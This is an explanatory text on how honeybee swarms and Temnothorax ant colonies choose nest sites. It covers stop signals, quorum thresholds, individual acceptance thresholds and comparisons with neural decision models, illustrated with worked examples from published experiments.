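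This would be sensible behaviour for a swarm. If both cavities are too small for the winter's honey, the swarm may still find a better one by waiting, but it gains nothing by delaying a choice between two excellent ones. Pais and colleagues simulated two equally poor sites and found that the tie lasted until scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm then chose.

A swarm cannot wait forever, because its bees live on the honey they carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that scouts could gradually increase their stop signalling. In the example with poor sites, the tie would break when $\sigma$ passed 3.56, and the swarm would settle for one of the sites. The strategy worked in their simulations, but observation would have to show whether real scouts signal more as a search goes on.

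This behaviour would also suggest that a swarm's preferences could depend on how good the sites are, as well as on how they rank. A swarm that only ranked sites against each other would have no reason to treat two equally poor sites differently from two equally good ones, because both pairs are ties. The modelled swarm does treat them differently, although none of its scouts compares two sites or counts a site's supporters.

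The evidence that real swarms wait in this way is indirect. Pais and colleagues point to the five-box trials on Appledore and reason that the swarms must have stayed deadlocked between the small boxes until scouts found the large one. But slow recruitment to the small boxes could explain the result without a deadlock. To separate the explanations, observers would need to give swarms two poor boxes and check whether support for them levelled off or kept climbing slowly. Timing the swarms would not be enough, since both explanations predict a delay.

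Whether the swarm waits also depends on the size of the quorum. If the quorum were 30% of the scouts, both poor sites in the example would reach it and the swarm would not wait. In real swarms, a quorum can also end the choice before stop signals break a tie. One of Seeley and Visscher's swarms started piping while its dances were still almost evenly split. Nobody has yet watched a swarm choose without stop signals, so it is uncertain how much real swarms need them to settle ties.

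When the sites differ in quality, a moderate amount of stop signalling widens the better site's lead and can lift it over the quorum. Too much creates a second stable outcome, in which the worse site wins because it happened to get ahead. Pais and colleagues also found that the swarm roughly follows Weber's law, as in the model without stop signals, but that with stronger signalling it needs a bigger difference in quality to tell two sites apart.

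### The likeness to choice in a brain

Neuroscientists had studied a similar contest in monkeys. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. Adams and Atterbury (2019), in *Optimal Decision Making with Limited, Imperfect Information*, outline a model of this choice named after Marius Usher and James McClelland. Two populations of neurons accumulate evidence, one for each direction, and the monkey chooses when one population reaches a threshold. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are their activity levels, then

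$$\frac{dy_1}{dt} = I_1 - k y_1 - w y_2 + \text{noise}$$

and the equation for $y_2$ has the same form. $I_1$ is the incoming evidence for the first direction, $k$ is the rate at which the population loses what it has accumulated, and $w$ is the strength with which the other population inhibits it. A swarm has a counterpart for each part of the model. Discovery and dancing build up support, loss of interest drains it, stop signals inhibit the rival, and the quorum is the threshold.

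The comparison interested biologists because the neural model can make the best possible use of noisy evidence. When $w$ equals $k$, their effects on the difference $y_1 - y_2$ cancel, and the difference drifts at a steady average rate towards the better-supported direction, with random fluctuations from the noise. When $w$ and $k$ are also large, the total activity settles quickly and only the difference matters. Psychologists call such a process the drift-diffusion model.

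It amounts to the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that *On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies* (Movahedi and Zamani, 2014) describes step by step. Suppose a glimpse of the dots is twice as likely if they are moving right as if they are moving left. The observer adds the logarithm of 2 to a running total, and subtracts the same amount after a glimpse that favours left to the same degree. The observer answers when the total passes an upper or a lower limit. For any given error rate, no other procedure reaches an answer faster on average. Moving the limits further apart makes the answers slower but more accurate.

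Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, asked whether insects choosing between two nests could match this performance by applying the mathematics of the neural model to three models of colonies. As Adams and Atterbury report, the model of house-hunting ants could do so only if individual ants had knowledge of both sites that real ants are unlikely to have. A model of bees in which scouts had to become uncommitted before switching sites was not optimal either. In the third model, scouts for one site could directly convert scouts for the other, and the model became optimal once no uncommitted bees remained. At that point, every scout one site gains is lost by the other, so the difference in their numbers of scouts describes the whole contest, as a single difference does in the drift-diffusion model.

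Movahedi and Zamani objected that the ant model ignores how ants respond to the number of nestmates at a site. They expected a model that included this response to be optimal but had not completed a proof.

The 2009 result was thus that, if colonies choose optimally, scouts should convert one another directly. In the 2012 experiment, scouts stopped their rivals instead. Marshall and the other researchers also identified a flaw in the direct-conversion model. If scouts ever lose interest spontaneously, even very slowly, the model deadlocks over two equal sites. Whenever one site gains a majority, more of its scouts switch to the other, until the numbers are equal again. Real scouts do lose interest, so a swarm that worked this way might never take off, or might take off divided.

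The team also modelled scouts that gave stop signals to every dancer they met, including dancers for their own site. This too failed to break the tie, because the larger group lost more members and its lead shrank. Of the three schemes they analysed, only stop signals aimed at rivals succeeded.

The drift-diffusion model has another problem as a standard for swarms. The statistical test is optimal for an observer who gains only by being right, but a swarm has to live in the cavity it chooses, and the second-best cavity may be nearly as good as the best. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* (2014) notes that the classic drift-diffusion model uses only the difference in quality between two options and ignores how good each one is. Between two equal sites that difference is zero, so only noise can bring the total to a limit, and the model takes longest to decide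 even though either site would serve the swarm equally well.

The stop-signal model avoids this, but it is not statistically optimal, at least at the settings that Pais and colleagues studied. They found that making the worse site a possible stable outcome could speed up decisions without making them less accurate, which would be impossible if the model were already optimal.

Brains and swarms also differ in how evidence arrives. UKRI's *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insects*, the summary of a research grant, points out that many neural models assume information about both options arrives at equal, steady rates, while a colony has to find its options. Brains and swarms share patterns of growth and suppression, but whether we can infer anything about minds from that similarity is a separate question.

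### Ties among three or more sites

The two-site result does not always hold when a swarm has more sites to consider. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2017) extended the equations to any number of sites. They proved that, with the rates Pais and colleagues had used, no amount of stop signalling can break a tie among three equal sites.

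A third site makes it harder for a small lead to grow. Suppose site A has a small lead over site B, and site C also has supporters. Scouts for C send stop signals to dancers for both A and B, but they meet more dancers for A, so A loses more scouts and its lead shrinks. The lead can grow only if recruitment is strong enough to outweigh this loss.

Reina and colleagues therefore vary the strength of dances and stop signals together. They define $r$ as the ratio of the strength of this signalling to the strength of what scouts do alone, discovering sites and losing interest in them. With three equal sites of value 5, the swarm stays tied when $r$ is 1. When $r$ is 3, it can stay tied or settle on one site, depending on whether a site gains a large enough lead by chance. When $r$ is 10, it always settles on one. The signalling needed to rule out a lasting tie rises roughly with the square of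 the number of equal sites, although a swarm will rarely find many sites of nearly equal quality.

Strong signalling is a disadvantage when one site is better than the others. If the best of three sites has a value of 5 and the other two are 90% as good, the only stable outcome at $r$ below about 2.1 favours the best site, but fewer than half the scouts then support it, which may not be enough for a quorum. With more signalling, the swarm can reach a firm decision for a worse site. Reina and colleagues suggest that scouts should start with little signalling and increase it gradually, so that the best site has time to get ahead before the competition intensifies. Pais and colleagues also propose a gradual increase, as a way to escape a tie between poor sites.

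In Pais and colleagues' model, every scout has the same tendency to send stop signals to rivals, whatever the quality of her own site, while in Reina and colleagues' model, scouts from better sites send more of them. The 2012 experiment cannot distinguish between the models because its two boxes were identical.

Stop signals also complicate Seeley and Buhrman's suggestion that dances fade because of a process inside each scout. Reina and colleagues observe that a scout who receives more stop signals as the contest goes on would also dance less, so other bees may cause some of the decline.

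### When a few stop signals have no effect

All these models assume that doubling the number of rival scouts doubles the inhibition. Real dancers may respond differently, since they usually ignore the first signals and stop after several. March-Pons, Pastor-Satorras and Miguel (2024), in *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making*, replaced the proportional response with one that stays weak until the rival group reaches a certain size and then rises steeply. One version is

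$$\sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(f-x_0)}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of scouts committed to the rival site, $x_0$ is the threshold and $a$ sets the steepness. They added this to a simplified form of List and colleagues' model, with two sites of quality 9 and 10 and a threshold of 30% of the scouts.

The modelled swarm decided faster than one with a proportional response, and hardly any scouts still supported the losing site at the end. But it chose the better site less reliably, because both groups of scouts grew undisturbed until one passed the threshold and started to suppress the other, even if it supported the worse site.

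March-Pons and colleagues combined the three effects in one score. They multiplied the final share of scouts at the better site by the probability of choosing that site, and divided by the time taken. The threshold response scored higher in nearly all their comparisons. That ranking depends on how much worse the wrong site is, and sites with qualities of 9 and 10 differ little. The threshold in their equations also applies to the size of the rival group, whereas the observations concern how many signals a single dancer tolerates before she stops. The two would match only if the number of signals she receives closely follows the number of her rivals.

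## How Temnothorax ants choose a nest

Scout bees dance longer for better sites, and these differences drive a swarm's choice. A *Temnothorax* scout, by contrast, either recruits nestmates to a site or doesn't. Once she starts, she recruits about as fast and for about as long whether the site is excellent or barely acceptable. A colony of a hundred ants can still pick the better of two cavities, even when the worse one is closer.

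### An emigration step by step

To start an emigration in the laboratory, researchers usually destroy the colony's nest by lifting off its roof. Some workers then leave to search the surroundings. Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002) found in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* that only about a third of the workers in a *T. albipennis* colony recruit during an emigration. The others stay put until a recruiter picks them up. According to *The influence of the few*, tandem runs depend on an even smaller group, a stable "oligarchy" that controls the flow of information about new sites.

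A scout that finds a cavity inspects it from the inside. Its floor area, ceiling height, darkness and entrance width all affect her response, and she may visit several times before she recruits. Pratt and colleagues estimated how fast ants go through each step, and *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015) later used their figures as a guide for a model. Scouts inspecting a good site began recruiting at a rate of 0.02 per minute, and scouts at a poor one at 0.015 per minute. If those rates are constant, the average delay is 50 minutes at the good site and 67 at the poor one. Scouts also moved from the poor site to the good one at a rate of 0.008 per minute, or about once in two hours. Pratt and colleagues set the reverse rate to zero.

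A scout first recruits other active ants, leading them to the site in tandem runs. The follower keeps tapping the leader with her antennae, and the leader waits whenever they lose contact. Each recruiter led about one tandem run every half hour. A follower inspects the site for herself, as a recruited bee does, and may then lead tandem runs of her own.

These averages make emigrations look slower than they are. A colony can begin moving as soon as its quickest scouts have started to recruit, and in a laboratory the new nest is often less than a metre away. The colonies in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* completed their moves in about 68 minutes on average. When the new nest is very close, scouts find it easily on their own, so the colony hardly needs tandem runs. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports an average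 of less than one tandem run per emigration over 44 such emigrations, and at least half of the colonies used none.

### The quorum as a switch

Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, described the switch from tandem runs to carrying in an American species with the equation

$$S = \frac{P^k}{T^k + P^k}$$

Here $S$ is the probability that the ant carries a nestmate instead of leading a tandem run, and $P$ is the number of ants she met at the site on her last visit. $T$ is the quorum, the population at which she is equally likely to do either. The exponent $k$ sets how abruptly she switches to carrying as the population grows. With a quorum of 10, an increase from five ants to twenty raises the probability of carrying from 33% to 67% if $k$ is 1, and from 6% to 94% if $k$ is 4.

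The quorum varies. Pratt found that an ant needs a larger crowd to start carrying straight away than to switch to carrying after leading a few tandem runs. In *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2017) observed that ants that know a site well from earlier visits often start carrying before any crowd has gathered.

Pratt tested whether ants detect a crowd by touch or by smell, and found that scouts needed direct contact with nestmates to detect a quorum. Pratt let colonies start moving into a nest with two chambers, one above the other, with a double layer of fine mesh between them. After five transports, Pratt replaced some colonies' nests with empty, unused ones. In other colonies, Pratt took the ants out and put them straight back, or shut them in the upper chamber, where scouts entering the lower one could not touch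 them. Pratt then released scouts that had missed the start of the move and recorded whether they led tandem runs or carried nestmates.

Scouts seem to judge how crowded a nest is by how often they bump into other ants. In a large nest, where ants meet less often, *T. albipennis* scouts switch to carrying nestmates at a higher population than in a small one. Judging the crowd takes about two minutes, and a scout's visits shorten by about that much once she starts carrying. She then stops monitoring the population and keeps carrying nestmates to the site even if researchers empty it. Scout bees are more cautious and stop piping if the crowd at their site thins out.

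Carrying moves ants about three times as fast as tandem running because the carrier doesn't have to wait for a follower. Carriers also get faster as they learn the route. Ants learn nothing about the route while being carried, but tandem followers learn it and can go back to recruit others. These recruiters then carry everyone else.

### Speed, accuracy and staying together

As in the computer model of a swarm, a higher quorum made choices slower but more accurate in the simulations by Masuda and colleagues, at every setting they tried. Real colonies seem to adjust this balance to their circumstances. Summarising earlier experiments, Masuda and colleagues report that colonies lower their quorum under harsh conditions and may then accept relatively poor nests, although the change in quorum may be small. A colony whose nest is gone also sends out more scouts than one whose nest is intact, and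 its scouts start recruiting sooner. Haste has another cost, which is that the colony is more likely to split between sites. Researchers measure how well it stays together with

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log N}$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the ants that end up at site $i$ and $N$ is the number of new sites. $C$ is 1 if all the ants are in one place and 0 if they are spread evenly. A colony split 90 to 10 between two sites scores only 0.53. When Masuda and colleagues simulated several equally good sites, adding scouts or making them recruit sooner sped up the move and lowered $C$.

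In a study listed on BIO5's publication page for the biologist *Anna R Dornhaus*, colonies kept surveying their surroundings after settling in a new nest and could correct a hasty choice by moving again.

A very low quorum could even make an emigration slower. Suppose a colony has 30 ants that could recruit and 60 that must be carried. If each carrier moves one ant every ten minutes, three times the rate of tandem running, 30 carriers would finish in 20 minutes. If the quorum is so low that only five ants know the route when carrying starts, and no others learn it, the move takes two hours. *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* identifies this possible paradox, that a quick decision leads to a slow move, and shows experimentally how the ants can avoid it. After carrying has begun, some ants lead tandem runs in reverse, from the new nest to the old one, which brings lost scouts back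 to help with the carrying.

Greater accuracy does not always take more time, though. The acorn ants chose more accurately, and no more slowly, when the two nests differed in more features. The trade-off applies when a colony makes the same choice with more or less caution, but here the choice itself was easier.

A quorum that suits one colony might be too high or too low for a colony of a different size. *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (2006) describes experiments in which researchers split colonies to make them smaller. The smaller colonies took longer to discover new nests, but no longer to reach a quorum or complete the move, because they lowered their quorum in proportion to their size. The ants may therefore compare the population of the new nest with that of the old one, which is possible in principle because recruiters travel between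 the two.

Among colonies of different natural sizes, however, the quorum was unrelated to colony size, so ants in large colonies started carrying nestmates when a smaller share of the colony had arrived. Large and small colonies in the field may differ in something besides the number of workers, or ants may adjust over time to the size of their own colony.

### Accepting a site or searching on

The estimated delays of 50 and 67 minutes suggest how a colony could choose without any ant comparing sites. If scouts hesitate longer at a poor site, recruitment starts earlier at the good one, and tandem runs and the quorum then amplify the head start. But Franks, Hardcastle and Collins (2008), in *Can ant colonies choose a far-and-away better nest*, gave colonies a choice between a good nest far away and a poor one much closer. Colonies could still choose the good nest, even though the longer journey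 should have cancelled its head start.

In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) proposed that scouts reject poor sites instead of hesitating over them. Each ant has her own fixed standard, $a$. When she visits a site of quality $b$, she perceives its quality as $b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error. If $b + \varepsilon$ is greater than $a$, she accepts the site and recruits to it. Otherwise she keeps searching and may come across the same site again. She remembers nothing about sites she has rejected.

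Robinson and colleagues simulated colonies whose standards averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 1, and gave the good site a quality of 6 and the poor one a quality of 4. The error also had a standard deviation of 1. On average, a scout accepts the good site on 76% of visits and the poor one on 24%. These values are arbitrary, because it is hard to measure how likely a real ant is to accept a site, but they are enough to show how the rule works.

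Suppose 100 scouts search for a nest, and each search is equally likely to lead to either site. On their first visits, 50 scouts reach the good site and 38 accept it. The other 50 reach the poor site and 12 accept it. The 50 scouts that have not accepted a site search again. If the chances of acceptance stay the same, the numbers change as follows.

| Visits per scout | Accepted the good site | Accepted the poor site | Still searching |
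|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| 2 | 57 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 21 | 12.5 |
| No limit | 76 | 24 | 0 |

Real scouts often return to the site they have just left, about 70% of the time by Robinson and colleagues' estimate. Including these returns makes the final split about 71 to 29, because scouts that reject the poor site take longer to reach the good one and have more chances to accept the poor site by mistake.

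The quorum turns this majority into a nearly unanimous move. In a colony with 30 scouts and a quorum of ten, the first round of visits in the table would give the good site about eleven supporters and the poor one about four. Scouts would begin carrying nestmates to the good site, and all the passive ants, which have judged neither site, would end up there. Even if the scouts searched indefinitely, the poor site would average only about seven supporters. This calculation leaves out tandem runs, which would usually widen the gap because the site with more recruiters gains more followers.

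Under the threshold rule, a scout can seem to hesitate even though she never waits. If only a poor site is available, a scout with a 24% chance of accepting it each time needs about four visits on average, compared with 1.3 for a good site. The delay between discovery and recruitment is therefore longer at the poor site. If both sites are available, most scouts that first reject the poor site find the good one instead of later accepting the poor one. In the worked example, scouts then make an average of two visits in total, whichever site they accept. In experiments with real ants, delays likewise depended on quality when colonies were offered one new nest, but not when they had a choice.

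The rule can also make an ant seem to have compared two sites. In an earlier experiment, 92% of the ants that switched from one nest to the other recruited to the good one. Robinson and colleagues' simulated ants, which had no memory of either nest, did so 98% of the time.

For a more direct test, the team attached radio tags to all 752 workers in six colonies and gave each colony one dark nest, which ants prefer, and two brightly lit ones. Thirteen ants led tandem runs. Those that had found the dark nest first typically recruited without visiting another, while those that had found a bright nest first typically visited two nests before recruiting. An ant that sampled several sites before picking the best would have had no reason to stop after the first. The average delay before recruiting was 20 minutes at the dark nest and 28 at the bright ones. That difference could easily be due to chance,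 but with only 13 ants, a real difference of that size could also go undetected.

Another 20 ants found the dark nest on their own, then a bright one, and then left for another nest before the quorum was reached. If the ants remembered that the dark nest was better, they should usually have returned to it. Eleven did, and nine went to the other bright nest, about what random search predicts. With so few ants, the true return rate could be as high as three-quarters, but the result is evidence against a strong habit of returning to the best site so far. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* also reports that colonies choose just as well when researchers prevent ants from comparing sites.

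Models based on hesitation also fit some of the evidence. In *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues (2005) simulated scouts that assess good sites more quickly and switch to carrying nestmates once a site reaches a quorum. Pratt reports that these rules were enough to explain the colonies' ability to choose the best site. The threshold rule has the advantage of explaining both the delays seen with a single nest and their absence when colonies have a choice, without assuming that ants remember the sites they have rejected.

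### Ants with different standards

If every ant had the same standard and judged without error, a colony could only sort sites into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose there are three sites of quality 4, 6 and 8, all equally easy to find, and every ant's standard is 5. The ants would reject the first site and divide equally between the other two, although the third is better.

Now suppose that a third of the ants have a standard of 3, a third 5 and a third 7. The least choosy ants accept any site and divide equally among all three. The middle group divides equally between the two better sites, and the choosiest ants accept only the best. The best site ends up with 61% of the ants, the second with 28% and the worst with 11%. The colony's support ranks all three sites, although each ant only sorts them into those she accepts and those she doesn't. In this example, a preference-like state that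 ranks all three would have to belong to the colony, because no ant has one.

The worked example with acceptance rates of 76% and 24% shows that errors of judgement can produce a similar ranking even in ants with identical standards. However, the behaviour of individual ants provides evidence that their standards do differ. Masuda and colleagues cite an experiment in which some ants kept rejecting a poor nest even when they could not reach a better one, while others from the same colony accepted it. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes later work by O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who found that workers vary in how long they stay in a potential nest and took this as a sign of different thresholds. Their simulation showed that such variation lets a colony choose well without any ant comparing sites directly. Visit length is an indirect measure of thresholds, though, since an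 ant might also stay longer because she is slower to assess a site.

In Masuda and colleagues' model, a few choosy ants can make a colony more likely to choose the better of two nest sites. Ants with a low threshold accept either site, and ants with a high threshold accept only the good one. At the start, 30 of the colony's 100 ants are scouts, half at each site, and the colony chooses the first site to reach 50 ants. If all the ants have a low threshold, the colony is equally likely to choose either site. Adding high-threshold ants favours the good site because those at the poor site never recruit to it, and after a while they move to the good site and recruit there instead.

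In a model by Masuda and colleagues in which 20% of the ants were choosy, colonies chose the good site about 70% of the time even when ants could not move between the new sites. Letting them move made choices faster and more accurate. In an infinitely large colony, the good site always has more ants than the poor one, so the mistakes in the model come from chance events in a small group.

A larger share of choosy ants slows a colony's choice if those ants linger at the poor site, because the good site needs them to reach its quorum. If they leave the poor site quickly, a larger share makes choices both faster and more accurate. With the rates that Pratt and colleagues estimated for real ants, the model predicts no trade-off between speed and accuracy as the share of choosy ants changes. This prediction is tentative because the model leaves out travel time and counts as "committed" some ants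 that Pratt and colleagues treated as still assessing a site.

### How the ants differ from the bees

A honeybee that discovers a site almost always dances for it, even if it is mediocre, whereas an ant often does not recruit to a mediocre site. Robinson and colleagues suggest that good cavities may be rarer for bees, so a scout that rejected a site outright might deprive the swarm of its best option. In both bees and ants, better sites gain support faster, because each bee dances more for a good site and more of the ants that find one recruit to it.

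None of the ant models described here includes a stop signal, which would let supporters of one site silence supporters of another. The sites compete only for scouts and for the passive majority. However, *Seasonality in communication and collective decision-making in ants* describes a pheromone that makes *T. albipennis* colonies better at avoiding low-quality nests and staying together in summer and autumn, though not after the winter. This pheromone discourages support for poor nests, whereas bees use the stop signal against supporters of a rival site even when that site is just as good.

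Ants may be able to manage without such a signal because a colony, unlike a swarm, does not have to move to one place all at once. A swarm's long warm-up before flight gives the remaining disagreement time to die out. An ant that detects a quorum starts carrying nestmates immediately, even if other ants are already carrying them somewhere else. The colony may then split for a time, but its members can still carry one another to a common nest, as many of the divided colonies in the *Symmetry breaking* experiments did.

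## Comparing sites when no insect has compared them

Under the threshold rule, a colony could pick the better of two nests without any ant comparing them. Most experiments don't settle whether real colonies do this, because scouts are free to visit both nests, and a few ants that have seen both might determine where the colony moves. The biologists Elva Robinson, Ofer Feinerman and Nigel Franks used automatic doors to test this, as they describe in *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*.

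### Doors that admit each ant to one nest

The team attached a radio tag half a millimetre square to every worker in six colonies of *T. albipennis*. The next day they lifted the roof off a colony's nest and offered it two new nests of equal size, one bright and one darkened with a red filter. A reader over each entrance detected the tag of any ant that arrived and switched on an electromagnet, which opened a small metal door. The door fell shut seven seconds later, so only one ant could get through at a time.

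In the restricted trials, an ant that had entered one nest could return to it freely but could no longer open the door of the other. The restriction ended when an ant first carried a nestmate or brood item into a new nest, the sign that a quorum had formed. In the control trials, the doors opened for every tagged ant. Each colony went through both kinds of trial, a week apart, and half had the control trial first.

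Three colonies had new nests 45 centimetres apart, and all three moved into the dark nest in both trials. The other three had new nests only 10 centimetres apart, and they split in five of their six trials. In the sixth, a restricted trial, the colony moved into the dark nest. The restriction did not noticeably slow the colonies either, since the median time before carrying began was 38 minutes in both kinds of trial.

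The doors probably caused some of the splits. A follower in a tandem run had to wait outside until the door closed behind her leader. When the nests were far apart, 12 of 14 followers then entered the nest their leader had brought them to. When the nests were close together, only 3 of 10 did, and most of the others entered the neighbouring one. This problem affected both kinds of trial, so it does not favour either. However, it leaves only three colonies as a clear test of accuracy.

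Three colonies are too few to show that restricted colonies choose as well as free ones. If each had picked a nest at random, the chance of all three choosing the dark one would have been one in eight, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. Decision times also varied widely, from 25 to 175 minutes in the restricted trials and from 21 to 107 in the controls, so a moderate delay could easily go undetected in six pairs of trials. The trials are still evidence against a drastic effect, such as colonies being unable to reach a quorum unless some ants have seen both nests.

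The doors stopped ants that had found the bright nest from moving to the dark one, but this mattered little because the dark nest attracted enough ants without them. Records of individual ants show that, while the colonies were deciding, about 16 different ants an hour visited the dark nest in the restricted trials and 15 in the controls. The bright nest had 12 an hour in the restricted trials and 8 in the controls.

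In the control trials, where ants could visit both nests, only 13 of the 115 active ants entered both before the quorum. Without the restricted trials, in which doors prevented ants from doing so, one could still have suspected that those 13 ants chose for the colony.

Ants that had been in the bright nest and then failed to get into the dark one made 4.3 further visits on average, compared with 2.3 for control ants that moved from the bright nest to the dark one. The threshold rule predicts this difference, since an ant that has found only an unacceptable nest should keep searching. But the closed door may have contributed, because an ant that cannot get in may try again.

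The experiment also provides a hint that some ants are consistently choosy. Thirty-eight ants were active in both of their colony's trials, and in each trial 11 of them switched nests or tried to. If switching were random, about three ants would have done so in both trials, but six did. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks suggest that these ants had high standards, but they still treat the idea that standards vary within a colony as a hypothesis.

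### What the colony has and no ant has

Just before the ants reached a quorum in a restricted trial, some had been inside the dark nest and others inside the bright one, but none had been inside both. Each could judge the nest she had visited against her own standard and sense how crowded it was, but she could not tell how many nestmates were in the nest she was unable to enter. So no ant could know that the dark nest was better or that it was attracting more support.

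Between them, the ants had information about both nests, but that alone would not amount to much, just as two strangers who each know half of a phone number cannot make the call. More importantly, the ants' separate judgements affected a single outcome. More ants gathered at the dark nest, so it was likely to reach a quorum first, and the ants there then carried the rest of the colony to it. The difference in numbers between the two nests reflected the difference in quality and helped determine where the colony went. A summative reading of the colony's preference has to account for this, because no member had a preference between the two nests based on having seen both.

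However, a colony can fail to choose between two nests even when its scouts have inspected both. When the nests were close together, both could reach a quorum at about the same time, and the colony then split between them.

### Removing bees that had visited both boxes

The bee researchers Kirk Visscher and Scott Camazine had already tried to prevent comparison in honeybee swarms. Lindauer believed scouts compare sites and abandon the weaker one, but his evidence came from the detailed histories of only three bees, according to Penn State's *The Mind of the Swarm*. Visscher and Camazine took swarms to the California desert, where natural cavities are scarce, and put one nest box about 100 yards north of the swarm and another the same distance south. Of the 80 scouts they followed in their first set of experiments, only three or four danced for one box and later for the other.

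More bees visited both boxes than danced for both. In the main experiment, about 18% of the scouts visited a second box. Visscher and Camazine caught and removed these bees in three trials. In three control trials, they caught such bees, marked them with paint and released them. Each of the six swarms agreed on a box and took off. Scouting lasted an average of about 13 hours in both groups.

The researchers also recorded which dances the dancers followed. Bees that had danced for one box followed dances for both boxes in proportion to how much dancing there was for each. They did not seem to seek out dances for the other box, as they might have if they were trying to compare it with their own.

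This is a weaker test than the experiment with doors because the boxes were equally good, so the swarm could not choose wrongly. The trials could show whether a swarm without scouts that know both boxes still reaches agreement, and how quickly, but not whether it could still find the better of two unequal boxes. Agreement was worth testing because, on Lindauer's view, scouts that change their minds help to bring it about. Another weakness is that removing a bee also removes her dances, whereas the doors left every ant in the colony.

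### One ant choosing alone

Individual ants can compare nests when they have to. An isolated scout will choose a nest if she has brood to look after. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, gave each scout of *T. rugatulus* three brood items, waited until she had carried them into a nest, and then removed its roof. Every ant that completed the move put all her brood in a single new nest. Tests like this let researchers compare one ant's choices with those of a whole colony.

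In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) offered isolated ants and colonies a choice of either two nests or eight. In both tests, half the nests were good, so random choice would succeed half the time. Isolated ants mostly chose the good nest when there were two, but with eight they chose a good one only 50% of the time, as Science News reports. Colonies did equally well with two nests and with eight, according to ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*.

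The difference seems to come from how many nests each ant has to assess. In a colony, each ant visited only one or two of the eight, while others covered the rest. An isolated ant had to visit more of them herself, which apparently overtaxed her. Her poor performance suggests that she was trying to remember and compare the nests. If she had followed the threshold rule and remembered nothing about the nests she had rejected, having eight nests instead of two would hardly have changed how often she accepted good ones or how often she accepted poor ones, so her accuracy would have stayed about the same.

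### Small differences and obvious ones

Isolated ants sometimes judge nests better than colonies do. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers kept one nest dark and varied the brightness of the other. Colonies picked the darker nest more often than isolated ants did when the two were almost equally dark, but isolated ants did better when the difference was large. On the easiest tests, isolated ants were right 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013).

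Colonies distinguish similar sites better than individual ants do because recruitment amplifies a site's slight lead. Sasaki and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that this positive feedback combines the ants' information and makes small differences easier to detect.

A colony may also benefit from having many ants with different standards. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* describes a model in which each unit can only accept or reject an option. Without errors of judgement, a unit distinguishes two nests only if its standard lies between their qualities. Suppose the ants' standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the two nests have qualities of 6.0 and 6.2. A given ant has a 2% chance of having a standard in that gap, but in a group of 100 ants, the chance that at least one does is 87%. One ant would give the better nest only a tiny advantage,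 but recruitment could enlarge it.

Feedback can also make a colony choose the wrong nest when one is clearly better. As Sasaki explains in Yong's article, if many ants find the bright nest early, they may reach a quorum there before other ants have built up support for the dark one. The ants at the bright nest do not know that the dark one exists, so its quality cannot affect their choice. This requires some scouts to be willing to accept even a very bright nest. An isolated ant, however, is likely to visit both nests before she decides, and she seldom confuses them when they differ greatly.

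### Tug-of-war and horse race

How long a choice takes can also indicate whether the options compete directly. Sasaki and colleagues tested two models originally developed for choices by vertebrates.

In the tug-of-war model, evidence for each option builds up, and the animal decides when the difference between the two totals reaches a threshold, as in the drift-diffusion model. Adding a second option therefore slows the decision. Suppose the threshold is 100, and evidence grows by 5 units a minute for a good nest and 3 for a poor one. The decision takes 20 minutes if only the good nest is available, but 50 minutes if both are, because the difference then grows by only 2 units a minute.

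In the sequential choice model, evidence for each option builds up independently, as in a horse race, and the animal takes whichever option reaches the threshold first. Suppose a good nest on its own takes 30, 50 or 70 minutes to win acceptance, with equal probability (50 on average), and a poor nest takes 40, 80 or 120 (80 on average). If the two race, there are nine equally likely combinations. The good nest wins seven of them, in 47 minutes on average, and the poor nest wins two, both in 40 minutes. Adding an option therefore speeds up the choice in this model. The effect is largest when the poor nest wins, because it can win only when it is unusually fast.

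The researchers tested 90 colonies and 92 single ants. They offered each colony or ant a good nest with an entrance 2 millimetres wide, a poor nest with an entrance 5.5 millimetres wide, or one of each. They timed each move from the removal of the old nest's roof until the last brood item was in a new nest. The table compares trials with two nests to trials with one.

| Trials compared | Tug-of-war prediction | Sequential choice prediction | Single ants | Colonies |
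|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | Slower with two nests | Faster with two nests | Slower | Faster |
| Poor nest chosen | Slower | Much faster | No clear difference | Faster |
| Good nest chosen | Slower | Slightly faster | Slower | No clear difference |

The first row is weaker evidence about colonies than it appears. The one-nest trials combine good and poor nests, but colonies that had both took the poor nest only about 18% of the time. Because colonies move into good nests faster anyway, the two-nest trials would tend to be faster even if a second nest had no effect on timing. The second row avoids this problem and fits the horse race, although it depends on the few colonies that chose the poor nest. Single ants also usually took the good nest when they had both, which would tend to make their two-nest trials faster too, but they were slower.

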